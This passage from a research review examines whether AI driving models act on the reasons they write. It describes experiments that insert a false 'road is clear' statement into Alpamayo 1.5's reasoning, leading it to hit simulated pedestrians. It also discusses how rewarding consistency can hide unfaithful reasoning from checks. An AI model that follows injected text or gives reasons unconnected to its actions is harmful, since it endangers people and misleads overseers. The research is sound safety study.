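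They checked the method by replacing the model's reasoning with an exact copy of itself. The planned paths did not change in step-by-step comparisons, so inserting text did not itself cause the changes seen in the other tests.

Inserted text could also make the model drive dangerously. The researchers put real obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The model always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. The text seems to have more influence when the obstacle is less conspicuous in the images.

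Nguyen and colleagues warn that the size of these effects is probably an upper limit. Alpamayo learned from real roads, so the simulator's graphics are unfamiliar to it, which may lead the planner to rely more on the text. The direction of the effects is still informative, since text about braking slowed the car and text about accelerating lengthened its path. For ORION, in contrast, scrambled words worked as well as sentences.

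Their results also show that checking whether a model's words and actions agree can be a misleading way to judge it. Alpamayo 1.5 scored worse than ORION on agreement, partly because it braked early and then crawled towards the obstacle while still producing text that recommended slowing down. ORION's reasoning therefore looked more faithful, although the meaning of that reasoning had no discernible influence on the driving.

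### What CausalDriveBench measured

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether driving models understand what causes a car to act as it does. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked on the right. The car keeps going because the light is green. The pedestrian doesn't affect the car yet, but would if they stepped into the road, and the van is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about distinctions of this kind, including whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

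The test covered ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6%, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four of the driving models scored worse than guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%.

Across the 13 models, the accuracy of the answers had almost no correlation with the error in the planned paths (r = −0.1), but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Because the correlation compares models with one another, it can show whether models that answer more accurately also plan better paths, but not whether a particular model's plans depend on its reasoning.

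A second test addresses that question more directly. The researchers described a change to the scene in words, had the models plan a new path, and compared it with 1,000 reference paths. ORION's path stayed practically the same in 98.7% of cases. The best driving model, WiseAD, changed its path substantially and in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, and the next best did so in 20.1%. But the camera images still showed the original scene, so an unchanged path could be partly justified, for example when the text described a red light and the images showed a green one.

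In an appendix, Chembu and colleagues describe inserting contradictory reasons into four models, using a single scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. The five reasons supported an emergency stop, caution because of a pedestrian, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. When the models had the camera images, all five reasons led to nearly the same path. Without the images, OpenREAD's paths began to spread out, but Alpamayo 1.5's did not, even when the researchers also hid the car's motion history.

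This result for Alpamayo 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, which both changed its path by editing the text. One scene is weaker evidence than 349 driving events, and a model with neither images nor motion history should have little besides the text to base a path on. The inserted text may not have reached the planner the way text does in normal use. The KAIST figures are probably the best evidence for ordinary roads, because they come from many real scenes. They indicate that the text has a moderate influence on the path, and the simulator trials suggest that this influence grows when the images are unfamiliar or the hazard is easy to overlook.

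### Training for faithful reasoning

If models don't reliably act on the reasons they give, developers could try to train them to do so. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study led from Stanford University with NVIDIA's research group, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Writing out reasons could help a model drive better even if the reasons misdescribed its decisions.

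The first experiment used 200 examples to compare the driving model Alpamayo before and after a round of training by trial and error. The later version often planned better paths even when its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. Better predictions therefore don't show that a model's explanations have improved.

The team then trained a planner of their own. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short label for the manoeuvre, and then outputs a path. A second model, which they call Pinocchio, checks five links:

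- the scene and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled examples of consistent and inconsistent links, and Pinocchio, a much smaller model, learned to reproduce those labels. During training, the planner received one reward for staying close to a human driver's path and another for passing Pinocchio's checks. The researchers trained the planner on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

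| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Plus a reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Plus a reward for accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 4% and 18% are differences in percentage points between the last row and the two rows above it. The path error was only 3.7% higher than with the reward for accurate paths alone. Most of the advantage over the third method came from links between the text and the path, but the third method was better at describing the scene correctly.

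Gemini supplied the labels for Pinocchio and also judged the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts. In a reassuring but inconclusive check on 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of the clear cases, depending on the link.

Foutter and colleagues also tested driving models on rare dangers, using Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 German scenes. Their planner gave both a fitting reason and a fitting path in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, which is the 1.6-fold improvement they report. This is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planner's reasoning responded to the hazard in 18.2% of scenes, and its path did in 31.8%. If the two were independent, both would still respond in about 5.8%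 of scenes (0.182 × 0.318). The result is therefore weak evidence that the reasons and the paths had become more closely connected. All the models missed most of the hazards.

### Why consistency is not enough

Foutter and colleagues are explicit that passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. They define a strictly faithful planner as one in which each step depends only on the step before. If o is what the car observes, z₁ the description, z₂ the justification, z₃ the manoeuvre and a the path, the probability of the whole sequence is

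p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

In such a planner, the path depends only on the text, so a justification that doesn't fit it would show that something else had influenced the path. In a real driving model, though, the last factor is p(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o), so the path can also depend directly on the observation o.

Suppose a car approaches a crossing behind another vehicle. The model describes a pedestrian on the crossing, writes that it must give way, chooses "yield" and plans a path that slows down. These outputs are consistent with one another, but the planner may be slowing down only because the vehicle ahead has its brake lights on, and would do so without the pedestrian. Only an intervention such as erasing the pedestrian or replacing the justification could reveal this. AutoVLA would probably have done well on a check that compares its stated direction with its path,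 but it responded little to edits.

Rewarding consistency might even make the problem harder to detect. The reward goes up whether the path changes to fit the reason or the reason changes to fit a path that the model would have chosen anyway. Either way, the mismatches that alerted Yu and colleagues to unsafe paths would become rarer. The same concern applies to *WorkDrive* (2026), which trains a model to drive through roadworks and also rewards agreement between the stated manoeuvre and the path.

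Alpamayo 1.5's reward for consistency may also have hurt its performance. The model scored 33.7 percentage points lower on CausalDriveBench than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general-purpose model that Chembu and colleagues treat as its parent. They suspect the reward because it ties the model's reasoning to ordinary driving and could penalise correct answers about unusual situations. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, lost only 2.3 points. This hypothesis is based on three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested it by retraining one of them with a different reward.

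The strict definition is also too demanding. "Nudge left" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so a planner that relied on those words alone would leave the road. A more sensible standard would require the text to determine the manoeuvre but allow the images to determine the details of the path. Researchers could test this by reversing the stated manoeuvre and checking whether the path, measured relative to the lane, changed to match.

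### From planned paths to accident predictions

The percentages from these studies don't apply to accident models, which have different inputs and outputs. But the same experimental method can be used on accident models, which can also make predictions without relying on the text.

Accident anticipation is the closest parallel to these driving experiments. A dashcam model that writes "cyclist approaching from the right" before it outputs a risk score could still compute the score from the video alone. Researchers could reverse the sentence, reword it, delete it and blank the video, as the KAIST team did. Changes in the score would be easier to interpret than changes in a path, because the score is a single number. If the model uses its text to compute the score, changing the sentence to "the cyclist has stopped and is waiting" should lower the score more than a paraphrase does. Erasing the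 cyclist from the video would show whether the sentence and the score both change.

Such tests should include bad visibility, when warnings matter most. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added severe noise to the camera images of a driving model. The model's planned paths failed, while its explanations stayed fluent but no longer had much to do with the danger. The paper suggests that a language model can fall back on likely phrases when the image is poor, while the planner has nothing similar to fall back on. If so, a fluent warning from a dashcam in heavy rain would not show that the model had recognised anything.

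Models that anticipate accidents have little time to give a warning, so it is difficult to check their explanations while the car is moving. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a large language model typically took 3.75 seconds to compare one reason with one path. A specialised model that outputs a verdict without writing text took about a tenth of a second but raised many more false alarms.

Developers of warning systems should also be cautious about making the score depend heavily on the text. Alpamayo 1.5 ran into simulated pedestrians because its planner followed a false statement that the road was clear. In a warning system, one wrong sentence could suppress an alert that the video alone would have triggered. A separate score based only on the video would reduce this risk, but the text could not explain that score.

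Severity prediction has less to do with driving. The model's input is a crash record instead of camera images, and an airbag code in that record can determine the predicted severity, just as a red light in an image can determine the path a driving model plans.

Checking that the stated reason is consistent with the output is also a weaker test for severity models than for driving models. Almost any serious-sounding reason fits the answer "fatal", whereas a path can visibly contradict "nudge left". A severity model could therefore pass every consistency check while basing its answers on the airbag code. To detect this, researchers would have to reverse the stated reason, separately remove the airbag code while leaving the reason unchanged, and compare how much each change shifts the predicted probability of a fatal crash.
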